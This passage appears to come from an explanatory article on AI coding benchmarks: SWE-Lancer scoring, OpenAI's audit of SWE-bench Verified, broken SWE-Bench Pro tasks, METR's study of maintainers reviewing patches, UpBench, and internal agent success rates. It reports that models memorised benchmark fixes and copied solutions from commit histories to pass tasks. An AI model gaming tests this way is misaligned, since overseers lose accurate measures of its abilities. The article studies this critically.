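According to a footnote in the December announcement, OpenAI left out 40 of the 237 original coding tasks because they did not run on its systems, leaving 197. These are probably almost the same tasks as the 198 in the July 2025 revision.

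If OpenAI used the same 197 tasks in February, GPT-5.3-Codex failed about 37 of them. The tasks that o3 failed in 2025 paid about $1,270 on average. At that rate, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed to earn about $47,000, a quarter of the money in the revised coding set. The amount could be larger, since the tasks that a much stronger model still fails may well be the big, higher-paying features.

The change of units has also caused at least one error. *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*, a page on the benchmark-score site LLM Stats, ranks GPT-5 first with 100%, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex at 81.4%. GPT-5 actually earned $112,000, about 59% of the money on offer. The site may have read the dollar amount as a score and capped it at 100%. A reader who trusted the ranking would conclude that OpenAI's models got worse at freelance work after August 2025.

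### How much of the rise is ability

Some of the rise comes from running the models with more reasoning. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 Thinking at high effort and GPT-5.2 Thinking at xhigh, so the 4.9-point gap between them reflects both a better model and more reasoning. The same is true of the much larger gap between GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fairest comparison in the table is between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, because both ran at xhigh, and the newer model scored 5.4 points higher.

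A client still benefits from longer reasoning if the bug gets fixed. But longer reasoning costs more to run, and SWE-Lancer does not subtract that cost from the model's earnings.

The missing 40 tasks make it harder to compare these scores with the first ones. OpenAI's deep research agent passed 46 to 49% of all 237 coding tasks in February 2025. If OpenAI had counted the 40 as failures, GPT-5.2 would have scored 62% instead of 74.6%. That would understate its performance, since no model can pass a task that doesn't run, but it would still be well ahead, so the choice of tasks cannot explain most of the progress since early 2025.

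Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, scores rose by 6.8 points on SWE-Lancer, 1.2 on SWE-Bench Pro and 15.1 on Terminal-Bench. SWE-Lancer scores may have risen more than SWE-Bench Pro scores because many Expensify bugs concern what appears on the screen, and OpenAI reports that its models improved at this kind of work over the same months.

Another possible reason is memorization, since a model that saw Expensify's public fixes in training could recall one instead of working it out. The scores alone can't distinguish recall from problem-solving, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified provides a way to check.

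### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 tasks, or about 82.

In most of these, the tests rejected working solutions. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

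If the remaining 418 tasks are sound, a perfect programmer who knew only the task descriptions would score about 84% without lucky guesses. The best models had reached 80.9%, so they were either solving nearly all the sound tasks or passing some of the flawed ones.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework used in the task.

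OpenAI then tested directly whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and let it question each model for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out anything the model had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini recited parts of both when given only a task's ID number.

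The audit did not cover SWE-Lancer, but the same questioning would work on it. I would expect memory to help somewhat less there.

 

SWE-Lancer's browser tests check what the app does, so a patch can pass whatever its functions are called. Remembering function names therefore helps a model little, but remembering a fix would still help it a lot. Models have probably seen Expensify's code less often than Django's, though.

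### The replacement had the same trouble

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which covers four programming languages, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken.

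An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code for each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. The 30% estimate lies between the rates from the two reviews.

Some broken tasks had overly strict tests or descriptions that left out requirements. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the rest, so at least 10 of the leading model's 80.3 points came from broken tasks.

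The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These histories record every change to the code. Cutting off the internet, as SWE-Lancer does, would not prevent this copying if the later history were left on the machine.

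OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build benchmarks specifically for testing models. SWE-Lancer partly meets that goal, because its tests were written for the benchmark, but its task descriptions come from ordinary public issues, which usually have gaps.

Private code removes most of the risk of memorisation. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code that the company licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best result in September 2026 was 38.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than Expensify's, so the gap between 38.8% and 81.4% does not measure memorisation. But it does suggest that success on Expensify's public issues may not carry over to other companies' private code.

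### Would anyone accept the patch?

A benchmark only checks whether a fix passes its tests, but Expensify's freelancers also had to get their fixes merged. In March 2026, METR published a study of what happens when project maintainers review patches that have passed tests.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and showed them 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

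Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' scores so that a 68% acceptance rate counted as 100%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions.

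The result probably applies less strongly to SWE-Lancer, because its browser tests should catch more functional failures than SWE-bench's unit tests do. But they can't detect messy code, and an Expensify reviewer could reject a patch for that alone.

METR's models had only one attempt, whereas a freelancer can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. OpenAI has tried this on a coding test called FrontierCode, where it instructed GPT-6 Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary complexity. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller today. METR found weak evidence that the gap had been widening, but that evidence disappeared when it included only models that had led the field at release.

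### Freelance jobs judged by people

Upwork, the marketplace where Expensify advertised its jobs, has built a test that includes human judges and a second attempt. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 completed jobs from the site, including translation, bookkeeping, engineering and software. The model must deliver what the client ordered, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a working program.

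Experienced freelancers turned each job post into a list of 5 to 20 requirements and checked the model's work against it. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every requirement marked critical or important. If the work fails, the model can receive the freelancer's comments and try again.

| Model | All jobs, first attempt | All jobs, after feedback | Software jobs, first attempt | Software jobs, after feedback |
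|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 53% | 63% |

All three models did far better on software than on the jobs as a whole. GPT-5 completed 53% of the software jobs at the first attempt, close to the 59% of the available money it earned on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks. The percentages imply only 19 software jobs, so the similarity could be a coincidence. But software was the models' best category, so SWE-Lancer may be a poor guide to freelance work in general.

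The jobs were also easier than average. Upwork's researchers chose simple, clearly described jobs with a fixed price. But the models had few tools and no web access, which probably lowered their scores.

Yi and colleagues also give a formula for deciding when human help is worth paying for. The expected value of a job is the chance of success times the value of the finished work, minus the cost:

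expected value = chance of success × value of the job − cost

Feedback raised Claude's chance of success by about 11.5 percentage points. On a $250 job, the price of many Expensify bug fixes, that is worth about $29, so feedback is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the average cost of a job. This calculation leaves out the harm a bad fix can do if nobody notices it. Upwork earns its money from human freelancers, so it has a reason to favour results that show their value.

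The Remote Labor Index, another test built on paid remote work, covers many industries and takes most of its projects from freelance platforms. According to Yi and colleagues, each project comes with the full brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work for comparison. UpBench's experts, by contrast, worked from the job post without seeing what the original freelancer delivered. A finished example can reveal expectations that the client never wrote down and that a list of requirements may miss.

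All these tests use past jobs, so a model could complete every old Expensify job and still be unable to do the work that freelancers get now. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also estimated how often coding agents finish real work for its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reported these estimates in November 2026. The tasks are grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need to finish them.

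| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the models. The rise overstates the models' progress if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, and understates it if they grew confident enough to hand over harder jobs.

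Even so, agents in October 2026 needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 81.4% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks eight months earlier, but those tasks are more clearly defined than research work often is. An Expensify issue describes one fault in one app, and a test checks whether the fault is gone. Success rates also varied widely by type of task within OpenAI. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

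The agents are also expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's use of them in October would have cost $2,400 a day, while the average SWE-Lancer coding task pays about $960. The daily figure may cover many tasks, but a business would still have to subtract such costs from a model's earnings to calculate profit.
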